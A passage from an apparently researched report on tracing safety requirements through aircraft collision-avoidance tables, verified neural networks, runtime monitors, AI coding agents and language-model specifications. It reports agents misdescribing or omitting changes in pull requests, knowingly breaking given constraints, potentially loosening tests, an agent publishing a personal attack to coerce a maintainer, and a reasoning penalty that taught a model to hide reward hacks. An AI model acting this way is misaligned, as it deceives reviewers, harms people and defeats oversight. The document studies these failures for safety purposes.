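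These links explain the table but don't show that it is safe. The program minimises an average, so it can allow a bad outcome in a situation to which the model assigns a low probability, much as training can worsen performance on people with bicycles to improve the average.

### Comparing the table with proven safe regions

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) checked the table against the constraint itself. For each advisory, they worked out a safe region of positions of the other aircraft from which no permitted pilot response can cause a near collision.

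Under an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the lowest path the pilot may fly is to react after the longest allowed delay, accelerate upwards at a quarter of g, and then hold exactly 1,500 feet per minute. Another aircraft that always stays more than 100 feet below this path is safe, because all other permitted paths are higher. Jeannin and colleagues proved such regions correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), the proof took hundreds of hours of human work.

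They then looked up the advisory for each of the 648 billion situations in the table, which took 480 processor cores about eight days. They counted a conflict when the table's advisory failed the safety condition and a different advisory would have passed.

Jeannin and colleagues found about 15 billion conflicts in the roughly 196 billion situations with no earlier advisory in force. Many were harmless, because ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later. They therefore proved a looser condition, which also accepts an advisory if a later one can still correct it. This left between 32 million and 899 million conflicts, depending on how quickly and how hard they assumed the pilot would react.

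In one conflict with the stricter condition, the airliner is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. Another aircraft is 600 feet higher and 4,000 feet away, descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and the two will be closest in 20 seconds. If neither pilot acts, the airliner climbs through the other aircraft's altitude well before their closest approach and passes about 560 feet above it. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". If the airliner's pilot obeys at once, the airliner levels off after gaining about 70 feet, and the other aircraft passes roughly 30 feet above it.

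Constraint SC.7 in TCAS II prohibits near misses like this one. A later advisory might still prevent the near miss. The ACAS X team had already found this behaviour in simulations and was correcting it, so the formal analysis wasn't the only way to discover it.

The results assume that the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed and that ACAS X knows both positions exactly. The comparison covers only the entries in the table, not the interpolated values between them, so Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test rather than a verification. Some conflicts are false alarms, because an advisory can fail the condition and still be safe.

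The safe regions work like a component contract because they don't depend on how the designers produced the table. Engineers can recalculate all 648 billion entries with new penalties and compare them with the same regions.

### Proving properties of a neural network

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs. Its table needed more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied a prototype that replaced the table with 45 small neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side.

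Engineers can compare such a network with the table, whereas a pedestrian detector has no such reference. But the table has finitely many entries, and the network also produces outputs for inputs between them. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance used 1.5 million simulated encounters, and even that many can miss a bad output between two tested points.

Network verification covers those points too. An engineer specifies a range for each input and a property that the output must have. A program then either finds an input that violates the property or proves that none exists.

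A very small network can illustrate the method. It takes a number x between −1 and 1 and computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each term can reach 1, so adding the two maximums gives an upper bound of 2, which is too high to prove the property. The program then handles positive and negative inputs separately. If x is zero or more, the second term is zero and the output is at most 1. If x is negative, the first term is zero and the output is also at most 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many possible inputs, so they prove the property.

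In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) call methods that stop at the estimate incomplete, because they sometimes return "unknown". Complete methods keep splitting the problem into cases until they reach an answer or run out of time. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units of the form max(0, x), so there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, splits a unit only when necessary. After splitting about 10% of the units, it could often eliminate the rest.

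They tested ten properties, including these:

| Situation | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft far away and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays on the good side of a limit | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timed out |
| Much the same | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
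| Other aircraft near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for the one network tested |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated by the one network tested |

The 41 proofs in the top row took four and a half days in total. The violation in the bottom row was a real discrepancy between the network and the table, to be corrected by retraining. The 35 violations were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so the property was too strict. A person has to decide for each violation whether to change the network or the requirement.

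None of the ten properties requires that the aircraft avoid a collision, so a network can satisfy all of them and still give advice that leads to one in a situation they don't cover. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an analysis of safe regions. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) did this for networks that give vertical advice, using the regions from Jeannin and colleagues. It found a case in which a network told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then unsafely reversed this to a descent at the same rate.

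### How large a network can be

The ACAS Xu properties have since become a standard benchmark. Checking them originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the annual competition for verification programs, each program has 116 seconds to check each of the 186 combinations of network and property (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, three programs solved all 186, proving that the property held in 139 and finding violations in 47 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

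The best program also proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, but it solved 63% of 60 deliberately difficult problems with smaller classifiers. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are even harder to verify. The organisers' vision transformers were shrunk to only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights to make verification feasible.

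Verification programs have bugs too. In a 2026 competition, one of the leading programs gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. An AI coding agent wrote most of the second-place program in two months. Ladner and colleagues want verification programs to eventually output proofs that other software can check, which would make it less important who or what wrote the programs.

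The main obstacle to verifying a pedestrian detector, more than its size, is specifying which inputs a property should cover. The inputs of ACAS Xu are physical quantities, so an engineer can write "directly ahead" as a range of angles. Nobody can write a similar range of pixel values that covers all photographs of a person pushing a bicycle. The image properties in the competition are therefore mostly about robustness, for example that the answer for one particular photograph stays the same if every pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its full range. Such a proof is useful against small disturbances, but it doesn't cover photographs of other people with bicycles.

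Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten pieces. In the worst case, a program that can only query the model would have to try them all, so verification is practical only for sets of texts with a simple structure.

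### SMIRK: a safety case for a pedestrian detector

Markus Borg, who had considered ending the trace at a "safety cage" around the network, later helped build one. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They kept the conditions simple: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

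The top requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It can go wrong in two ways, by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something else ("ghost braking"), and each has its own requirement below the top one. The network must identify pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, and it must reject images that don't resemble its training data. (At 70 km/h, a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds.) Below these come numerical targets:

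- 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres
- at most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 metres
- at most one false detection per 1,000 images
- in 99% of sequences of five images, no pedestrian missed in more than one image
- position correct to within 50 centimetres
- at least ten images processed per second

The chain continues from the targets to requirements for the data, then to the data, the trained model and the tests. The safety case consists of 34 linked documents and other items, even though it covers only one pedestrian on an empty road.

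The targets also show why links between numbers need a satisfaction argument. Suppose a network misses 7% of pedestrians in single images, and its errors in successive images are independent. It would miss a pedestrian in two or more of five images about 4% of the time, but the sequence target allows only 1%. To meet the sequence target, it could miss at most about 3.3% of pedestrians in single images.

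SMIRK's safety cage has two main parts. One applies simple rules, such as that pedestrians don't fly. The other is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it. It reconstructs images less accurately when they differ from its training data, so a large error suggests that an image is unfamiliar. If the image seems too unfamiliar, SMIRK doesn't brake in response to it.

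The cage therefore protects against ghost braking but makes the other hazard, failing to brake for a pedestrian, worse. If a pedestrian wears a costume that the autoencoder has never seen, the cage may reject a correct detection. Borg and colleagues chose this trade-off because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian but can't do much about a car that suddenly brakes by itself. This reasoning assumes an attentive driver, as Uber's software did when it suppressed braking for a second. Anyone who wants to reuse SMIRK's cage in a driverless car needs a traceability link from the cage to this assumption.

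### Moving the constraint to a monitor

A runtime monitor checks a learned component while the system is in use and switches to a fallback when it detects a problem. Engineers can then trace the system-level constraint to the monitor and the fallback, without guaranteeing anything about the learned component itself.

For collision avoidance, the monitor could compare each advisory with the safe regions. If the advisory passes, the pilot receives it; otherwise, the monitor picks another that does pass. The check consists of a few formulas, so engineers can write low-level requirements for it, link them to the code and review every line without having to trace inside the network.

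Adding a monitor reduces availability, meaning how often the system does its normal job. A monitor with the strict condition would overrule the ACAS X table in those 15 billion situations, about 8% of the ones checked, and pilots would again receive many of the alerts that the designers had worked to avoid. The percentage could be quite different in real flights, because some situations are much more common than others. A monitor with the looser condition would overrule the table far less often. In at least 10 billion further situations, no advisory passed either condition, so the monitor would have no proven fallback.

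A monitor for unfamiliar images can also raise mostly false alarms, because such images are rare. Suppose it examines 10,000 images, ten of which are unfamiliar. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly rejects 1% of the familiar ones. That makes about 109 rejections, of which about 100 are needless. If the car stops each time, passengers will complain, and someone will propose making the monitor less sensitive.

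This is the same temptation as with TCAS sensitivity, and upward tracing can help with it. The monitor's threshold is a single number that a person chose for a reason, so it can have a trace link and a recorded rationale.

A monitor is also limited by the quality of its measurements. One that compares the car's stopping distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle doesn't need to recognise pedestrians, but its radar has to detect them.

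### Can anyone trace inside the network yet?

Interpretability researchers try to find out what the parts of a trained network do. If they could show that a group of units detects bicycles and that braking depends on it, engineers could link a requirement to those units and inspect them after each retraining.

Researchers can find units that respond to recognisable things, but to establish a trace link they would also have to show that the units respond to every relevant image and that no other part of the network can override them. Showing this is at least as hard as verifying the network's output, and it also requires a formula for "bicycle", which nobody has.

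A network's internal units can also change while its outputs stay the same. ReluSplitter, a program described by Kaulen and colleagues, rewrites networks in this way. Such a rewrite could break a link to a particular unit even though the network is exactly as safe as before. A link could also survive retraining when the network has become less safe, if the unit still responds to bicycles but the rest of the network no longer uses its output.

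Training-data attribution traces a network's answer back to the training examples that influenced it most. In principle, engineers can measure an image's influence by removing it, retraining the network and comparing the answers. Doing this for a million images, at an hour per retraining, would take 114 years on one machine, so researchers use approximations. If the network misses a child in a white raincoat, attribution might lead engineers to the 5,000 pictures of plastic bags, which links from data to requirements can't do. But the engineers would first need to know about the missed child, and they would learn only why the network missed that child, not how many others it misses.

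Both methods are therefore more useful for investigating a known failure than for showing that a requirement holds. SMIRK's safety case doesn't depend on explaining how its network works internally, and the properties in the 2026 competition concern only inputs and outputs.

### What each method guarantees

| Method | What it guarantees | After the component changes |
|---|---|---|
| Links to penalties, model or training data | A reason for each recorded choice, nothing about behaviour | Update the links |
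| Tests | Behaviour on the tested inputs | Run them again |
| Comparison with safe regions | No near collision from the table entries that pass, if the assumptions hold | Keep the regions, repeat the comparison |
| Network verification | The stated property for every input in the range, if the verification program is correct | Repeat the proofs |
| Runtime monitor | The constraint, as long as the measurements are right and a safe fallback exists | Keep a monitor based on rules, retest a learned one |
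| Interpretability and data attribution | Nothing yet, but useful clues after a failure | Repeat the analysis |

An engineer who retrains the ACAS Xu networks can repeat all 186 checks in at most six hours, so the checks can serve as an automatic test for every new version. The team that adds pictures of plastic bags to a pedestrian detector has no such list of properties, so it still has to retest the detector on each group of people.

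## Do traces keep AI coding agents within system constraints?

A person can read a function in ordinary code and follow its link to a requirement, which should make ordinary code easier to protect than a trained network. But AI agents now write code faster than people can read it. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, running commands and editing code. Given a task such as "make the conflict check faster", it typically works until the tests pass. It is then in much the same position as the engineer who lengthened the time step in the air traffic tool.

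Coding agents can write so much code that it is hard to trace by hand. According to *ReqToCode*, AI-generated code typically has no link to a requirement unless a developer adds one. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026), Monperrus reports that a team of three to seven engineers used OpenAI's Codex to build a million-line codebase in five months without writing a line by hand. That is about 6,700 lines a day, or 330 functions if each is 20 lines. At one minute per link, linking each function to a requirement would take someone five and a half hours a day.

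Monperrus proposes maintaining the specification and treating the code as disposable, since an agent can regenerate it. In his experiment, Claude Code wrote a simple coding agent from a 926-word specification, and the new agent then implemented the same specification. He advises specifying what a program does, not how, and treating anything left out as "intentionally undefined". Following this advice would be risky for derived requirements. The ten-second step describes how the air traffic tool works, so an author might omit it, and the next version could check once a minute.

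### Descriptions that don't match the code

Reviewers who can't read every line depend on the agent's description of its change. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests (proposed sets of changes that a project can accept or reject) from five agents. Descriptions seriously mismatched the code in 1.7% of them, and the rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

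The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the automatic score found only 55% of the mismatches that human annotators identified in a sample. The score only compares the length of the description with the size of the change and checks whether the kinds of file and task it mentions match the change. A description that says "speeds up conflict check" but omits the longer time step could easily pass.

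The annotators also classified 432 partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions. In 45% of them, the agent claimed changes it hadn't made, and in 22% it left out significant changes. The omissions are more worrying for system-level constraints, because a reviewer who looks for a promised change will notice it's missing but has no reason to look for one the description doesn't mention. Omissions were the most common problem in refactoring, where an agent restructures code that already works.

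*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents describe individual commits precisely but are worse than people at summarising a whole pull request. A trace link based on the summary could therefore miss some of the agent's changes.

### Constraints that agents notice and still break

In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents obey constraints written directly into their instructions. They took 358 tasks based on real GitHub issues and added about eight constraints to each, such as editing only one directory, keeping a public interface unchanged, or reproducing a bug before fixing it. They tested ten models in 19 combinations of a model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools. They then used simple rules and a language model to check both the code and the record of how the agent had worked.

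The best combination, which used Claude Opus 4.8, satisfied 70.1% of the constraints. It solved 43.6% of the tasks but passed every checklist item in only 19.0%. In at least 24.6% of all tasks, its code therefore worked but failed at least one item. The tests alone would hardly have shown this, since the same agent solved 45.3% of the tasks when it had no constraints to follow.

Zhu and colleagues also used a language model to classify about 20,700 failures by seven of the other models according to cause. In 38.2% of the failures, the agent apparently hadn't noticed the constraint. In 21.9%, it had understood the constraint but prioritised something else, usually working code, a simpler solution or a conflicting constraint. This second cause is local optimisation in the sense used here, and it was the most common reason agents changed more than they were allowed to. A lack of technical ability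 explained only 5.2% of the failures.

These causes are guesses, because the classifying model was given the constraint and the explanation of why the agent had failed it, but not the agent's reasons. An agent that never mentions a constraint may have overlooked it, or noticed and ignored it. More capable agents broke fewer constraints overall, so newer models may do better than those in the study.

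The 19.0% is also a strict measure, because a command missing from the final report counts as much as a broken interface. An agent fails the checklist even if it correctly breaks a minor constraint to meet a more important one. A language model generated the constraints, although five engineers checked a sample and found 94% of it feasible. Most of the constraints are about testing, the order of work and which files to change, and none of the ten categories covers physical safety.

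Even so, the result is discouraging for traceability. These agents had every constraint in their instructions, so they didn't need traces to find them. A trace can help an agent that would otherwise miss a constraint, but it may not stop an agent from taking a shortcut that breaks a constraint it was already given.

### Making sure that the links exist

One remedy, *ReqToCode*, tries to prevent missing links by turning each requirement into a named constant in the code. A program generates these constants from the project's requirements database, such as SWR_101 for "Validate sensor range on input". A developer or agent then refers to the constant in the function that implements the requirement and in its tests. When someone retires the requirement, the compiler shows warnings wherever the code refers to it. After a grace period the constant disappears, and any code that still uses it no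 longer compiles.

The compiler can detect references to requirements that no longer exist, whereas an ordinary comment with a requirement number would remain in the code, out of date. But it can detect only these invalid references. If an agent writes a function without any reference, the code compiles normally. The paper lists this as a limitation and says the method guarantees "structural presence, not semantic correctness". The only evaluation is that the tool's developers use it on the tool itself, with no comparison group and no count of mistakes prevented.

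*TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to find missing links. Its five agents clarify the requirements, design the program, write it, test it and validate it. The validator builds a graph linking each step or condition in the requirements to the design, and the design to the code. If the graph has a gap, the validator tells the designer or the programmer to fill it, for up to three rounds.

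A complete traceability graph can catch omissions. For example, an older system, ChatDev, wrote a function for a tourism application but left out the condition that the agency must be logged in. In a complete graph, that condition would have no link to the code.

Chen and colleagues compared TraceDev with ChatDev and another multi-agent system, MetaGPT, on 125 use cases from the tourism application and a school system. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the underlying model, TraceDev passed 54% of the tests for the tourism application, against 23% for ChatDev and 19% for MetaGPT. The results for the school system were similar.

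It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the graph. Without the validator, the share of functions a language model judged present fell from 55% to 40% (in a trial with a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2). Without the testing agent, the share of passed tests fell from 47% to 14%. The graph therefore seems to help agents remember what to build, and running tests seems to help them build it correctly. A language model also wrote the evaluation tests, and the researchers kept only those that the original program passed, so the tests don't cover any constraint the original violated.

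TraceDev's links between design and code are weak evidence that the code implements the design correctly. TraceDev creates them by looking for a matching definition or call, so a function with the right name but the wrong contents still gets a link.

### Reminding the agent of earlier requirements

Agents often work on the same program for many rounds, and can break in one round what they built in the previous one. *RepoTrace* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that disconnected a command-line tool's existing "schedule" command while adding a new one called "critical".

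RepoTrace is designed to prevent this by giving the agent a note before each change. The note lists files the agent will probably need to change and older code the change might affect. To produce it, RepoTrace maps which files refer to which others, then uses a language model to compare the new requirement with this map and with its records of earlier requirements. With this note, the agent added "critical" separately and left "schedule" alone.

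Liu and colleagues tested RepoTrace on 26 tasks with 227 rounds in total. Each round adds a requirement, and an agent passes only if its program meets all the requirements still in force.

| Model | Rounds passed without RepoTrace | Rounds passed with RepoTrace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.1% | 36.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 16.2% | 36.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 23.4% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 11.9% | 11.4% |
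| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code | 44.7% | 54.9% |

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the simpler scaffold (the top row), RepoTrace raised the share of earlier rounds' tests that still passed from 57% to 89%, cutting failures on old requirements by about three quarters. This is the best evidence so far that tracing helps agents preserve what already works. However, Qwen3.7-Max didn't benefit, and moving DeepSeek-V4-Pro to Claude Code helped it more than RepoTrace did. With only 26 tasks, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

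Before the agent starts work, RepoTrace also records which code each requirement is expected to involve. The record does not show whether the agent implemented the requirement, so if the agent fails in round three, the note in round four may still describe that requirement as part of the existing program.

### Turning written instructions into checks

More than 60,000 public code repositories contain an instruction file for agents, often called AGENTS.md. Agents read these files but don't always obey them. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) presents a tool that uses language models to translate the instructions into small programs that check the agent's work. The tool intercepts prohibited commands and reports which rule they violate. Other checks search the code for forbidden patterns or examine dependencies between parts of the program. When a rule is too vague for these checks, a language model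 judges the change, but it can only issue a warning.

A rule that the user interface must not import code from the database layer is about the closest thing to a system-level constraint in these studies, because checking it requires looking at more than one component. Breaking this rule may be the quickest way for an agent to get data onto the screen.

Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. One group of runs had only the instruction file, another also got comments from a language model acting as a critic, and a third got ContextCov's error messages.

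| | Final code with no violations | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Instructions and critic | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Instructions and ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The first column favours ContextCov, because the same checks that guided the agent also decided whether its code was free of violations. The column shows that agents can usually fix a violation when a program reports it, but not that the checks match what the developers meant. People who examined 384 of the violations the checks had flagged in existing code agreed with only 83% of them. The code in these projects also predates instruction files, so a language model had to write the files from existing documentation.

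The second column is fairer because it uses the benchmark's own tests. The improvement over instructions alone is statistically significant by itself (p = 0.031), but not after correcting for Sharma's three comparisons. Still, the checks don't seem to have stopped agents from fixing bugs. The critic made compliance worse, which is a reason to be careful about using one language model to supervise another.

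### A shortcut with every link intact

Suppose someone asks an agent to speed up the air traffic tool's distance check. The agent makes this change:

```
trace(REQ_123);
for (t = 0; t <= 1200; t += 60) {   /* was t += 10 */
```

The reference to REQ_123 is correct, and the function still has its old name and computes distances. But the loop now checks once a minute, so it can miss two airliners that approach each other head-on. The remedies would work quite differently here.

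| Remedy | What it checks | Response to the change |
|---|---|---|
| ReqToCode | References lead to existing requirements | The code compiles |
| TraceDev | Requirements lead to design and code | No link is missing |
| RepoTrace | Nothing; it adds information for the agent | The agent may learn which earlier requirement is at risk |
| ContextCov | Code follows the written instructions | An error, if an instruction limits the step to ten seconds |
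| Simulation of fast head-on traffic | The tool flags the conflict | The test fails |

ReqToCode has a second mechanism that might help. It can compare dates and report that the code has changed since anyone last edited the requirement. However, it would report a harmless clean-up of the same function in the same way.

Even with ContextCov, whether the agent gets an error depends on how the rule is checked. If ContextCov only checks for a step of ten in the loop, an agent could keep that number and skip five out of every six distances. A simulation would also catch this if it started the encounter at several different times, and six starts, ten seconds apart, are enough. With a single starting time, the one-minute version would still detect the conflict two times out of three, so the simulation could miss the change.

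The agent must not be able to weaken the simulation either. In *Generation and Verification*, a study of an assistant for car software, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) argue that "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check". They therefore let developers run the checks themselves on any code. An agent that can edit the tests could also loosen one that its code fails, so a project needs to prevent the agent from editing tests of system-level constraints.

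A link to the recorded reason for the ten-second step is still useful. Without it, an agent that sees only a failed test might try to make that one test pass without learning what any faster version has to achieve.

### Safety-critical code and very large codebases

None of these studies tests whether traces keep an agent from violating a safety constraint. The study by Zinovyeva and colleagues comes closest. Their assistant writes C and C++ code for AUMOVIO, a car parts supplier, where comments above each function cite the numbers of the requirements it serves. A program looks up these numbers and gives the model the full text of each requirement. One requirement, for example, might say that a function must check that the engine speed is between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute. The model therefore gets the first step of an upward trace automatically.

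But the researchers checked the 822 generated functions only for violations of coding patterns, not for whether they met those requirements. They also excluded every rule that requires understanding how data moves through the program. The generated C code scored better than the engineers' own, though the researchers attribute this to how their checks score code rather than to better code. Every version of the assistant received the requirement texts, so comparing the versions can't show how much the texts helped. In a two-week trial, nine developers used the checking tool more than the tools that write and edit code.

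Checking a safety constraint directly is harder than looking for patterns. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) describes an attempt to write formal specifications for software in Scania trucks. The researchers struggled because the written requirements were poor and relied on unstated company conventions, such as how to interpret a variable's status field. They could fill the gaps by studying the existing code, but an agent writing a new module may have no such code.

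There is also little evidence from large-scale work. TraceDev's programs have about 400 lines per use case, and the command-line tool in the RepoTrace example has 13 source files. ANCHOR and ContextCov use real projects, some of them large, but each task is a single bug fix or similar change. The million-line codebase built with Codex is large enough, but Monperrus gives no figures on whether the agents stayed within its constraints.

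Coding agents do make the missing experiment much easier to run. Testing whether links and recorded reasons stop people from taking a dangerous shortcut would require about 280 engineers, but researchers could give the same tasks to agents in a day or two. They would need many different tasks, because running one task a thousand times shows only how agents handle that task. They could also add an automatic check to the comparison and count how often the agent saw the constraint and took the shortcut anyway.

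## Can a language model's behaviour be traced to a written specification?

Coding agents get many of their constraints from task instructions, but much of a language model's behaviour isn't specified there. Whether a model admits that it is unsure, or asks before deleting a user's files, depends largely on how its developer trained it. Several developers now publish documents describing the behaviour they aim for.

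OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. According to *Our approach to the model spec*, it contains both background values and explicit rules, and the company has a process for changing individual elements. Anthropic calls its constitution for Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*, the "final authority" on what Claude should be like, and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it.

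Microsoft followed in September 2026 with a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. THE Journal, in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, reported that the draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Models that obeyed this requirement would avoid most harmful local optimisation. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

Treating these documents as top-level requirements is an outsider's analogy, not the developers' description. Everything below the document is supposed to serve it, as with top-level requirements, but many of its clauses describe character or judgement, which are hard to test. Another difference is that an aircraft doesn't read its requirements, whereas Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude to read.

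### Which links are public?

A specification might include a clause that a model should act "within an agreed-upon scope of autonomy". Engineers could link this clause to a training example in which a model asks before deleting a customer's files, a grading rule that lowers the model's score if it doesn't ask, a test with a new situation, and records of what the model did in real use. They can't link it to particular weights, for the same reason they can't with a pedestrian detector.

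OpenAI has published the most about testing models against a specification. In *sharing the latest model spec*, it released the Spec's source text and a set of test prompts for anyone to use. The instructions in *model spec evals*, a copy of the code for running the tests, show a run of 587. A language model grades the answers, and each section of the Spec gets a score. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the company's production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

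In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain how they split Claude's constitution into sections and generated training examples from them. Anthropic also promises to report where Claude departs from the constitution, for instance in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models.

Grading rules are the hardest link to check from outside. Neither the Model Spec nor the constitution lists the rewards and penalties for each clause. Kutasov and colleagues write that fully aligning a leading model will require further methods, such as a way to ensure rewards are consistent with the constitution.

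The links to tests also have gaps. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives the example of GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model whose system card discusses how to avoid destroying data but doesn't clearly evaluate whether the model stays within the agreed scope or pauses for approval when it should. In a traceability matrix, the clause covering these behaviours would have an empty cell in the tests column.

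Tracing backwards from an incident is harder. Anthropic (2026) recounts how a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. Linking the attack to a clause against coercion would only confirm that the agent had misbehaved. As GovAI points out, outsiders often can't tell whether such an incident is isolated or a sign of a systemic problem.

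### The penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Google has described a case in which a grading rule went wrong. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether the model is cheating. A model might, for example, pass a programming test by copying the expected output into its code. Such shortcuts are called reward hacks because the model gets the reward without doing the task as intended.

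*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning in one training run. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent during the run. But features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

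Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, and that the number of hacks grew by the same 26%. At the end there would be 126 hacks, about 46 of them silent. The number of silent hacks would have quadrupled, while the number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. (The 61% is a much bigger drop because it counts terms. A model can mention a hack in fewer words.)

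A team that measured progress by how often the model talked about hacking would have judged the penalty a great success. This local optimisation breaks the constraint that people must be able to detect hacks by reading the model's reasoning.

The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so including it probably caused the drop. But there were only two runs, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a larger model.

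Would a trace have caught the mistake? A bare link from the penalty to its purpose would not, because the penalty did serve a legitimate purpose, to discourage shortcuts. A useful record would also need to limit what the penalty may be applied to. This one is invented:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Penalty | Lower score for exploiting a flaw in the task |
| Purpose | The model solves tasks as their authors intended |
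| May read | Final answer, code, commands |
| Must not read | Written reasoning |
| Reason for the limit | A model penalised for mentioning hacks may learn to stop mentioning them |

An engineer who planned to extend the penalty to the reasoning would find the last two rows and stop. But Google extended it by accident, so nobody would have known to look up the record.

An automatic check would be more reliable. Before each run, a program could submit the same solution to the grader twice, once with reasoning that includes an admission of a hack and once with reasoning that doesn't. If the scores differ, the grader is using the reasoning, and the run shouldn't start. This check is a component contract for the grader, and it takes very little compute compared with training a model. The record still matters, as it did for the half-second limit on the car's perception, because it documents why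 the two scores should be equal.

Even under the contract, a penalty on the answer alone could change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. That effect was apparently small in Google's comparable run, but a developer would have to keep measuring silent hacks to be sure.

### Does training towards a clause work elsewhere?

A link from a clause to a training example shows what the example was meant to teach, but the model may learn something narrower. If every example about the scope of autonomy concerns deleting files, the model might learn to ask before deleting files but still send emails without permission.

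Kutasov and colleagues studied this with fictional situations in which a model can reach its goal unethically, by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on different sets of examples and measured how often it acted unethically.

| Training examples | Size in tokens (word pieces) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
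| Similar situations, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind, but more of them | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because the model was given about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations very similar to the test and still misbehaved nearly as often as before. Examples with explanations of the good behaviour worked much better.

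The last row shows the most encouraging result for training towards a written document. The model only gives advice in the training examples, whereas in the test it acts by itself. The researchers produced the examples by dividing the constitution into sections, generating dilemmas and drafting answers. Claude then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant section. Misbehaviour was about 1% with this rewriting step and 19% without it.

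Each example therefore had what engineers would call a trace link to a section, though the researchers don't use that term. Claude used the link when it compared the answer with the section's text. Comparing results with and without the last step doesn't isolate the link's value, because removing that step also removed a second draft. A general instruction to improve the answer might have achieved some of the same reduction.

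The researchers also checked whether the improvement extended beyond the three situations. Training on close copies of the test improved the test score but not the results of separate automated audits. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such copies, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The model trained on advice did better than the models trained on copies in an older version of the audit.

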